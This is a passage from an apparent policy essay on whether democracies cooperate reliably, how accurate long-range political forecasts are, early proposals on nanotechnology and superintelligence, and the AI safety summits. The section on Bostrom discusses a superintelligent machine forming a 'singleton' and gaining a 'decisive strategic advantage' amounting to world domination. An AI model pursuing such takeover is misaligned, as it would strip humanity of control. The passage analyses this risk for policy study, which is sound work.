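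Early research suggested that when a state went to war, its allies joined it only about 25 per cent of the time. But many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, or do not require members to fight at all. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined what each treaty required in wars from 1816 to 1944 and found that states met their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Democracies were less likely than other states to break their commitments. Great powers were more likely to, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

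Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in "Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies" (2004) that elections remove the people who made a promise, and the next majority may not value it. Voters may also like having an alliance but object to fighting for it. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of an ally at war.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch asked whether a state fought alongside its ally, while Leeds asked whether it did what the treaty required. Both could be right if democracies promise less, because a country could then keep nearly all its promises and still not be much help in a war. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking an agreement, so they sign agreements they can probably keep. Democracies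 are more inclined to promise only to consult an ally, and when they do promise to defend one, they more often attach conditions.

Nieman and Gibler doubt that regime type has any effect on how reliable an ally is. Countries with peaceful neighbours need smaller armies and find it easier to become democratic, so a safe environment could explain both why a state is democratic and how it treats its allies. Once they account for the environment, they find no difference in reliability between democracies and other states.

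This research suggests that democracies are at best slightly better allies than other states. Most of it concerns decisions about war, so it may not apply to promises about chips or AI models. If it does, Leeds's other findings are a bad sign for any coalition led by the United States, because it is a great power and, on V-Dem's measures, its political institutions have recently changed a lot.

### Iraq, Russia and the strain with Washington

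The Iraq war of 2003 split the democracies badly. Britain, Australia, Spain and Poland supported the invasion, and France and Germany opposed it. Turkey's parliament failed to approve a request to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. These governments disagreed about how serious the threat was and whether war was the right response, and their similar political systems did not help them agree.

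Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced the best example of democracies acting together. Within days the G7, the EU and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system. More than 30 governments restricted exports of chips and other technology to Russia. These measures were costly for some of the countries involved, especially Germany, which had relied on Russian gas.

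Most of the countries that imposed sanctions on Russia were European states that feared it or countries with close security ties to the United States. India, Brazil and South Africa are democracies but did not join, and India bought far more Russian oil than before. Singapore joined, though Freedom House rates it only Partly Free.

The United States has since become much less committed. *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* (Carothers, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has made only one effort to increase sanctions on Russia, in October 2025, and has paused or weakened existing measures several times. European governments have remained committed. The UK government's *Co-chairs statement* (2026) records that over thirty leaders joined a February 2026 call on support for Ukraine at the invitation of Britain, France and Germany.

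The United States has also put direct pressure on its allies. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 20 per cent on the EU, 24 per cent on Japan and 25 per cent on South Korea, which later deals reduced to 15 per cent. He put high tariffs on Brazil for prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, who had plotted a coup. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. He withdrew the threat within days, but had earlier refused to rule out taking the island by force. Using force would have breached at least the spirit of the first pledge for joining the Concert of Democracies.

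This reflects a change in stated policy as well as Trump's temper. The US National Security Strategy of December 2025 dropped the traditional commitment to promoting democracy worldwide. It also accused the EU and mainstream European governments of threatening democracy themselves (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In May 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "the bedrock of a durable partnership is not based on idealistic values".

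In January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). One was the UN Democracy Fund, the Community of Democracies' main achievement. Another was the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 countries that, according to Lawfare, had recently been working on guidelines for governing AI. The United States had helped build the coalition and chaired it in 2023.

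Some allies are now planning for a less dependable United States. In a speech at Davos that January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together. Franklin (2026) suggests that the rift could even help AI safety, because China may be more willing to talk to European governments that no longer seem to follow Washington.

The Democrats won back both houses of Congress in November 2026, and a future president could reverse much of this. That is only partly reassuring to an ally, because the next election could undo any policy that was restored. Gartzke and Gleditsch described this weakness.

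### Which kinds of cooperation lasted

Broad bodies can survive for a long time without doing much. The Community of Democracies is 26 years old and still issues statements. Whether members keep taking costly action is a better test than whether a body survives. Countries cooperating on a narrow task against a shared threat have done better by that test. European governments have kept up sanctions on Russia for more than four years, and the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023. None of the broad bodies has got its members to bear comparable costs.

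The comparison is a little unfair to the broad bodies, because governments form narrow coalitions when they already agree on something. There are also few cases of either kind.

A country may also leave a body that has a narrow task. The bodies Trump ordered the government to leave included the Global Counterterrorism Forum and an agreement against piracy in Asia. In May 2026 the United States suspended its part in the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, which it had run with Canada since 1940. A Pentagon official complained that Canada had made too little progress on its defence commitments, according to Charter 97's *U.S. Pulls Out Of Defense Council With Canada* (2026).

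It also seems to matter whether the other members can carry on when the strongest one loses interest. The Europeans could keep up pressure on Russia because the EU has its own sanctions law and a large market, and because much of the frozen Russian money was in Belgium. Canada could not do the same, because a two-member board can do little after one member loses interest.

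## What US intelligence forecast for 2015, and how accurate long-range political forecasts are

People remember the predictions about China and about a league of democracies partly because they failed. An official report with many forecasts for a single year is a fairer sample. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a small group that does strategic analysis for all the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2015* in 2000, the same year as Clinton's speech on China and the first meeting of the Community of Democracies.

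The NIC spent 15 months on the report and relied on outside experts more than on secret information. The NIC held conferences on subjects such as democratisation, migration and American economic power. Treverton (2021), who chaired the NIC in President Obama's second term, wrote in an essay also called *Global Trends* that secret information hardly helps with questions about events more than a year ahead.

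David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, told Pavgi (2014, *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*) that it was a set of "explorations" rather than predictions. But much of it states flatly that things "will" happen by 2015, so it seems fair to judge its accuracy.

### Ten forecasts for 2015

| Forecast | By 2015 | By 2026 | Mark for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing will probably have much less control over information | The government censored the internet heavily | It still did | Wrong |
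| China will use foreign technology to build naval and air forces that can act against Taiwan and in the South China Sea | It had a much stronger navy and was building bases on artificial islands | It was the main military rival of the United States | Right |
| Russia will drift towards authoritarianism, but not to Soviet extremes | Putin dominated politics and the main media | Repression was much harsher | Right |
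| Russia will be unable to project significant conventional military power | It had seized Crimea and begun bombing in Syria | It had launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine but not conquered it | Wrong |
| NATO will have accepted many, but not all, Central and Eastern European countries | Nine more had joined since 2000 | Montenegro, North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden had joined too | Right |
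| Economic issues will matter more than security between the United States and Europe | Trade talks were under way, but Crimea had revived fears about security | Ukraine and Greenland had made security central again | Partly right |
| No broad and lasting coalition will form against the United States | None had | China and Russia were closer, but there was still no broad coalition | Right |
| World economic growth will return to the high rates of the 1960s | Growth was well below them, with a deep recession in 2008–09 | It was still well below them | Wrong |
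| Terrorism will keep shifting from state sponsors to loose transnational networks | Al-Qaeda and Islamic State were the main threats | Their offshoots were still active, especially in Africa | Right |
| American economic, technological, military and diplomatic influence will have no equal | It had none | The United States still led overall, but China was close in several areas | Right |

Six of the ten claims were right, but this is not the report's success rate, because ten claims are a small share of a long report and someone else might choose or mark them differently. In late 2014, with the rouble collapsing, Gordon still defended the NIC's picture of Russia as a great power in decline. The NIC had also written that Russia would "lack the resources to impose its will" on its neighbours. A generous marker could call that forecast partly right, because Russia has so far not managed to impose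 its will on Ukraine. But the NIC wrongly inferred from Russia's weakness that it would not use much force.

Most of the correct forecasts extended trends already visible in 2000. China had been growing fast for two decades, NATO had admitted three eastern members the year before, and Putin was already centralising power. Treverton thought the report had done "pretty well" but relied too much on straight-line projections at a time when globalisation looked promising. Optimism about globalisation and information technology underlay the forecasts of weaker Chinese censorship and booming world growth, as well as Clinton's speech. A single popular belief can therefore cause errors in several forecasts at once.

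The NIC had more confidence in its population forecasts, and its global forecast was nearly right. It expected 7.2 billion people in 2015, and there were about 7.4 billion. But it also expected AIDS to shrink South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million. The population instead grew to about 55 million, partly because HIV treatment became widely available. Forecasts of even slow-moving trends can be wrong if those trends depend on what governments and drug companies do.

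The NIC was too pessimistic about arms control. It thought prospects for deals between the major powers were dim, and that any formal agreement would probably have limited verification. But in 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, a nuclear treaty with on-site inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, so the forecast looks more accurate now than it did in 2015.

The NIC warned in its report that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons against "the United States itself", and it expected Afghanistan to remain a haven for terrorist groups. It did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the American response, including two long wars. The Washington Times (2012) called the failure to foresee the attacks the report's biggest miss, but it was wrong to complain that the NIC had not mentioned the possibility of terrorism on American soil.

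Many other statements can't be scored as right or wrong. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) did "not rule out" some political reform in China by 2015, and thought that Iraq "could" develop a nuclear weapon. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who wanted the NIC to give explicit probabilities that people could test. The NIC came close once, when it gave a "better-than-even chance" of military confrontations in East Asia. North Korea shelled a South Korean island in 2010, but a single outcome can't show whether the odds were right.

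### The four alternative futures

The report also described four scenarios from workshops in 1999:

- **Inclusive Globalization:** Most people gain from trade and technology, and the great powers stay at peace.
- **Pernicious Globalization:** Elites do well, most people do not, and weapons of mass destruction spread.
- **Regional Competition:** Europe, Asia and the Americas turn to their own regions, protect their high-technology industries and neglect global institutions, but do not fight.
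- **Post-Polar World:** The US economy stagnates, the alliance with Europe decays as American troops leave, and rivalry in Asia brings China and Japan to the brink of war.

In 2015 the world was closest to the Inclusive Globalization scenario. As in the scenario, incomes in China and India had risen quickly, the great powers were not fighting one another, and the worst wars were in the Middle East and Africa.

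By 2026 the world looked more like Regional Competition, with broad tariffs, contests over chips and weaker global bodies, though the war in Ukraine does not fit that scenario. The quarrel between the United States and Europe resembles Post-Polar World, but the cause is different, since the US economy has not stagnated. Glenn Corn, a former senior CIA official, told The Cipher Brief (2025) that the new US security strategy's treatment of Europe was a "shock". Twenty-five years earlier, the NIC had listed the collapse of the alliance, partly over trade disputes, and a new global epidemic among possible "discontinuities".

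A list like this can prepare people for surprises, but the NIC gave none of these futures a probability. With four scenarios and eight discontinuities, something on the list was likely to look like a good prediction later.

### How later editions changed

The NIC published a new edition roughly every four years, and it gradually lost confidence in American primacy. The 2004 edition described international alignments as more in flux than at any time since 1949 (Defense One, 2020). The 2008 edition forecast a multipolar world by 2025. By 2021, according to Treverton, the NIC expected no state to dominate and China to compete with a coalition around the United States.

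In 2000 the NIC thought most states would probably remain democracies "in some sense", but in the 2021 edition of its forecast it expected less democracy and weaker multilateral institutions. On V-Dem's count, autocracies outnumbered democracies by the end of 2025.

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) also became warier of tying its forecasts to specific years. It left the year out of the title of the 2017 edition of *Global Trends* to avoid "a false precision". In the 2021 edition, the NIC looked ahead to 2040 but wrote that it was not trying to predict specifically what the world would be like that year. This caution was honest, but it also makes the accuracy of both editions harder to judge.

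There may be no more Global Trends reports. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote them. Her office, the ODNI, said the group's draft for 2025 broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that she abolished the group because its warnings about climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

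### Tetlock's test of experts

The best-known evidence on how accurate political forecasters are in general is Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts in a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that an expert typically rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose strength at the next election, keep its position or gain strength.

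Tetlock then compared the experts' forecasts with those from simple rules, such as predicting that things would carry on as before. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. Specialists also struggled to forecast more accurately than experts from other fields.

Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and that the second group did especially badly on longer-range forecasts in their own field. Rowen's forecasts for China had this weakness because they relied on a single rule about income.

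Most of these questions looked no more than five years ahead, so the study can't show whether forecasting is impossible over longer periods.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

A small side project from the same research looked further ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes, including one about Russia and Ukraine. Over 25 years, about 12 per cent of the possible nuclear changes and 23 per cent of the possible border changes happened.

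The researchers used the Brier score, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

| Topic | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border change and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

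Proliferation specialists did clearly better than the others, and they didn't do it by predicting that every country would go nuclear. When they put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though that average was calculated in hindsight.

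Specialists had no advantage on border questions, where error also grew about 2.5 times faster with time. On the 25-year border questions, both groups had an error score of about 0.15. Forecasting the true average of 23 per cent for every question would have scored about 0.17, so the forecasters had only a little skill. They also tended to underestimate the chance of change.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The samples were tiny, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period. A nuclear war before 2022 could have changed the ranking, because the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the others did and would have scored worse on that question.

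The study also tested whether forecasters understood how risk accumulates. Most forecasters who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for the later periods. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. For example, if a plan needs an alliance to last ten years, and the alliance has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each year, the chance that it breaks at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

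### Trained forecasters and AI

Tetlock's later work found people who forecast much better than the average expert. In a tournament that US intelligence ran from 2011 to 2015, his team identified the best of thousands of volunteers and called them superforecasters. Training, teamwork and averaging many people's forecasts all improved accuracy. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) notes that such crowd forecasts are often more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis, though intelligence agencies have not adopted them systematically.

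Most questions in that tournament closed within a year. The results show that some people are consistently good at judging whether, for example, a ceasefire will hold until March, but leave open whether the same people can judge if an alliance will hold until 2036. On short questions, following the news closely helps, and forecasters soon learn from their mistakes. A ten-year question gives them almost no feedback. Averaging forecasts probably still helps with long-range questions, since in the study of nuclear weapons and borders it helped most at 25 years.

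Better evidence is hard to get from old documents, partly because many of their forecasts are vague. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the foundation commissioned a study of long-range forecasts but found the results hard to learn from.

Forecasters also disagree with each other about AI. For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. The questions were not about geopolitics, but a government seeking advice on an AI treaty could face the same split, with no record of AI catastrophes to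 settle it.

A more modest approach is to break a long question into short ones. CSET's *Future Indices* described three ways that tensions between the United States and China over technology might develop by 2025, and used crowd forecasts of measurable trends to judge which was becoming more likely. Forecasters find out within months whether they were right about each trend. But someone still has to judge what the trends together imply about the long question, and the crowd's record on short questions doesn't show how accurate that judgment will be.

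## Proposals on nanotechnology and superintelligence from 1986 to 2014

The first people to write about runaway technology were mainly forecasting machines, whereas the National Intelligence Council set out to forecast world politics. They discussed politics only to say what should be done about the machines, and they made many of their geopolitical assumptions in passing. Several of those assumptions still appear in current AI proposals.

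### Drexler and the leading force

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a nanotechnology based on assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so their number could double repeatedly. Drexler treated assemblers and advanced AI as one political problem because either could multiply a country's power very quickly. He supposed, for example, that automated systems might do engineering a million times faster than people, so whoever had them for a year would gain a million years' worth of engineering.

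Nobody has built an assembler like this, but most of Drexler's political argument would apply to AI alone. He called whoever was ahead when the breakthrough came the "leading force". He expected it to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage" and probably to use that advantage to stop opponents from catching up. He considered seven strategies and thought none would work by itself.

| Strategy | Drexler's objection |
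|---|---|
| Researchers refuse to do dangerous work | Others would do it |
| One country or alliance bans the research | A more repressive state could take the lead |
| All countries agree to a ban | No clear line separates dangerous research from ordinary research, and inspectors could miss a small laboratory |
| One power imposes a ban by force | It would have to conquer nuclear-armed states, and nobody could trust it to obey its own ban |
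| The democracies race ahead alone | The Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could |
| Rivals keep a balance of power | Falling behind by a single day could be fatal |
| Rivals develop the technology together | Both sides would have fearsome weapons, and whoever struck first might win |

Drexler's own plan combined parts of these approaches. The democracies would keep a large enough lead to proceed carefully, and use the time to build "active shields", automatic defences that could destroy dangerous machines but not attack anyone. They would also try to reassure the Soviet Union by making the project's institutions as open as possible, letting the Soviets take part, and not threatening any government's control over its own territory. Drexler thought the plan could probably work even if the Soviets refused to join.

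Drexler openly assumed that the democracies together led the world in most areas of science and technology, and he saw "no reason why we cannot maintain that lead". He also openly assumed that the Soviet Union would see no advantage in attacking democracies that were strong but did not threaten it. He did not say whether the democracies would act together. He wrote "we" throughout, and his plan did not provide for disagreements among them.

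The Soviet Union broke up five years after the book came out, but this only slightly weakens the argument, which assumes a hostile rival but not specifically the Soviet Union. The argument also depends on the democracies being ahead, so their lead is a load-bearing assumption in RAND's terms. Drexler was right about the lead in 1986, when the Soviet Union was far behind in computing. He also warned that the democracies might panic if they felt they could lose the race, and China is a much closer competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in computing.

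The two halves of the plan also conflict. If the Soviets had started building assemblers in laboratories on their own territory, the democracies would have had to either let them catch up or break the promise to leave them alone. Soviet leaders would presumably have noticed this, so it is hard to see why the promise would have reassured them.

### *Unbounding the Future*

Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit returned to the subject in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), published as the Eastern bloc was collapsing. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, has put the book online. Chapter 13 describes what the three authors took to be the conventional expectations of the time, so grading those expectations assesses a common view of 1991 rather than their own forecasts.

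People expected the collapse of communism to lead to a freer and more democratic world. They were right for about 15 years. Most of Eastern Europe became democratic, though Central Asia did not. Much of the worldwide gain in democracy has since disappeared, though some of it remains on V-Dem's index if every country counts equally.

The second expectation was that a weaker Soviet threat would loosen the ties between democracies. NATO would weaken, the United States and Europe would drift apart, and trade disputes with Japan would matter more than the military alliance. For three decades this was mostly wrong. NATO doubled from 16 members to 32, and the alliance with Japan survived. The ties did loosen badly in 2025 and 2026, with American tariffs on allies and threats over Greenland, but by then Russia had invaded Ukraine and the threat to Europe was growing. A change in American politics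 seems a better explanation than Washington feeling freer to quarrel with its allies because Russia is much weaker than the Soviet Union was. Russia was weaker still in the 1990s, when the alliance held.

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit then imagined how nanotechnology might arrive in such a world. In one scenario, Japan builds the first working device and keeps the details quiet. Europe follows, and then the United States joins the race. None of them is especially hostile, and all have been at peace for years, but disputes over trade in older products spoil cooperation on the new technology. Their armed forces start secret programmes, leading to an arms race between allies. In 1986, by contrast, Drexler had treated the democracies as a single team.

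In the hopeful scenario, the democracies together "hold the decisive lead", trade freely with one another and block critical technologies from reaching "the world's remaining dictators". This closely resembles Amodei's chip-sharing plan. The scenario relied on Western countries' Cold War export controls, but in 1994 those countries dissolved the committee that coordinated them. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and left each member to decide what to export.

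The chapter does not mention China. It gives Japan the lead because Japan had been growing fast for decades, but Japan's economy stalled soon afterward. Nine years later, the National Intelligence Council made the same kind of mistake by extending the trends of the 1990s.

### A global security system or giving up the research

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that starting early would cost a great deal and gain a country a few years at most. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack for much of that time. The leaders of a democracy would also probably refuse to start a war against a large country that had not provoked them, even if they had found a way to disarm it. This last point would not apply to an autocracy, so his argument depends partly on which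 country is ahead.

Gubrud therefore expected several roughly equal powers. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the leaders, with Russia, China, India and Israel among those that would join in. He thought this would be more dangerous than the nuclear stand-off because self-replicating factories could produce weapons so quickly. He gave the example of a factory that can copy itself every 15 minutes. A country that started an hour late would miss four doublings, so its rival would have 16 times as many factories. Each side would want to start first, and whichever was ahead would be tempted to attack before the other caught up. He argued that advanced AI could lead to much the same situation without assemblers if it ran factories and armies without people.

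Gubrud proposed an "integrated international security system", which he called "in effect a single global regime", though countries would keep their own domestic laws. It would start with nuclear disarmament, a ban on weapons in space and agreements letting countries monitor what the others were building. Gubrud was more hopeful than Drexler about verification because he wanted inspectors to look for preparations to mass-produce weapons, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. Proposals to verify an AI treaty by monitoring large data centres also assume that large operations are harder to hide than small ones.

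Gubrud admitted that such a system would need unprecedented cooperation and would probably collapse if countries kept threatening one another. Countries have continued to threaten one another, and the New START nuclear arms treaty has lapsed.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He called for relinquishment, which meant giving up research into technologies that were too dangerous, including some kinds of nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics. He thought this was politically possible because the Cold War was over. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had been at war with an implacable enemy, whereas the new race was driven largely by commerce and habit. That was a reasonable description of 2000, but it has aged badly.

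Joy knew that verification would be difficult, since companies would use the same technologies for ordinary purposes. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. This is a poor precedent, because the convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union signed it, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty banning chemical weapons, which Joy also cited, is a better model because it has inspections.

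The replies to Joy were mostly about technology and society. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the development of these technologies was inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, raised an objection that also applies to Kurzweil: technological prophets tend to leave out how societies respond, which makes one future look unavoidable.

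### Bostrom's singleton and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

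A singleton is attractive because it could solve problems that separate states might not be able to, such as arms races. Bostrom cited Gubrud on nanotechnology for this point, and cited Drexler for the idea that a breakthrough could give someone a decisive lead and so create a singleton. The danger is that a bad singleton might last forever. People can leave a badly run state, other countries can overtake it, and successful neighbours offer an example to follow, but a world government would have no other countries around it. The type of regime therefore matters a great deal, and the concept of a singleton does not specify one.

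Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, citing a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The recent American withdrawals from international bodies go against that trend, but a few decades of reversal need not end a trend that has lasted thousands of years. Because he gave no date, the prediction is too vague to score.

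In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether the first AI project would get one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. With a lead of six months and a transition of two weeks, the leader finishes the transition long before anyone else starts it. If the transition takes 20 years, rivals have plenty of time to copy, buy or steal what they need. World politics affects this calculation mainly through the length of the lead, although Bostrom also considered whether governments would notice a project and take it over.

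A country with a decisive advantage may decide not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes this as an opportunity to create a singleton. Washington could have built up its arsenal and threatened to attack any country that tried to develop a bomb. The other option was to hand control to an international body, which the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Soviet Union did not trust the terms, and the plan failed.

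Bostrom listed several things that deter people from seizing power, including uncertainty, cost and the difficulty of coordinating. Conspirators, for instance, have to worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". He doubted that these would restrain a superintelligent machine as much. The point about insiders also applies to coalitions of states, since a junior member might wonder what the strongest member will do with the technology once the coalition has beaten its rival.

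Bostrom favoured international collaboration because it would reduce haste and the risk of war, leave more time for safety and spread the benefits more widely. He suggested agreeing to use superintelligence for the good of everyone before anyone knew who would develop it first. A state that might lose the race has a good reason to promise to share. This argument was sensible in 2014, but it gets weaker as a leader emerges, because a government that believes it is far ahead has less reason to insure against losing.

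### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

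Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

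*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Setting *μ* to 1 gives these results:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if they know each other's skill, because a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer safety precautions. This complicates the case for treaties that depend on openness, but the model doesn't include inspectors, who could check safety measures as well as skill.

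Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and making agreements to escape the race. But merging can also increase enmity between the teams that remain. In the simplest case, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. If four teams with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk stays at 50 per cent. With only three teams at the start, the same change raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent. A coalition of democracies could raise the risk in this way if it made China much more hostile.

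Nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out most of the geopolitical assumptions that a real plan would need. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, so Britain would fear an American success as much as a Chinese one. The type of regime makes no difference, and the model has no alliances, elections or wars. It also has no government above the teams, and in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a regulator.

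### Which assumptions lasted

| Assumption | Early writers | Later AI strategies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is first could dominate everyone else | Drexler and Bostrom stated it, but Gubrud doubted it | Keeping a democratic lead; threatening to sabotage a rival's project |
| The democracies are ahead and can stay ahead | Drexler stated it | Keeping a democratic lead |
| The democracies will act together | Drexler left it silent in 1986, and he and his co-authors questioned it in 1991 | Keeping a democratic lead; export controls |
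| The democracies will stay democratic | Mostly silent | Keeping a democratic lead |
| Inspectors can detect cheating | Gubrud and Joy thought it possible, but Drexler doubted it | A treaty to limit superintelligence |

Similar assumptions do not prove that one writer influenced another. Bostrom cited Drexler and Gubrud, so their link to his work is certain, but someone designing an AI strategy in 2026 could easily have arrived at the same assumptions without reading any of the three.

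Gubrud came closest to questioning whether democracies would stay democratic. He warned that automation could leave large numbers of people without work, and that the resulting economic insecurity could bring demagogues to power, even in advanced countries. The V-Dem Institute downgraded the United States before any unemployment on that scale occurred, so a plan has to allow for democratic decline during the race as well as after it.

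The early writers also said little about who would own the technology. Drexler wrote about a leading force, which sounds like a government, and the teams in the race model could be anyone. Private companies built the most advanced AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The company had not chosen to exclude them, and the allied governments had no say. None of these writers planned for a split between the company that builds the technology, the government that controls access to it and the allies that depend on it.

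## The AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes

No one built the international arrangements that Drexler, Gubrud and Bostrom proposed, but in 2023 governments began to build one of their own. Britain invited them to a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier models, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

The outline of the plan was fairly clear by the end of 2024, though no single document described all of it. Governments would agree on what the risks were and set up institutes with enough experts to test frontier models. The institutes would align their methods so that one country could rely on another's results. Governments could then build firmer rules on this work, such as a shared level of danger beyond which no company should release a model.

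The plan depended on at least four assumptions:

- The United States, whose companies build most frontier models, would keep supporting it after the 2024 election.
- Governments would continue to see catastrophic risk as a serious problem that they shared.
- China would take part.
- Voluntary commitments would harden into rules over time.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they promised to study the risks together and meet again. They also accepted that their policies might differ according to "national circumstances", so the declaration did not require any of them to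 change their laws.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This was an early sign that developers might not follow through on voluntary commitments.

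The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the series. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to publish safety frameworks, including Zhipu.ai from China and two from the United Arab Emirates. Each framework would explain at what level the company considered a risk intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If a company could not reduce a risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce them.

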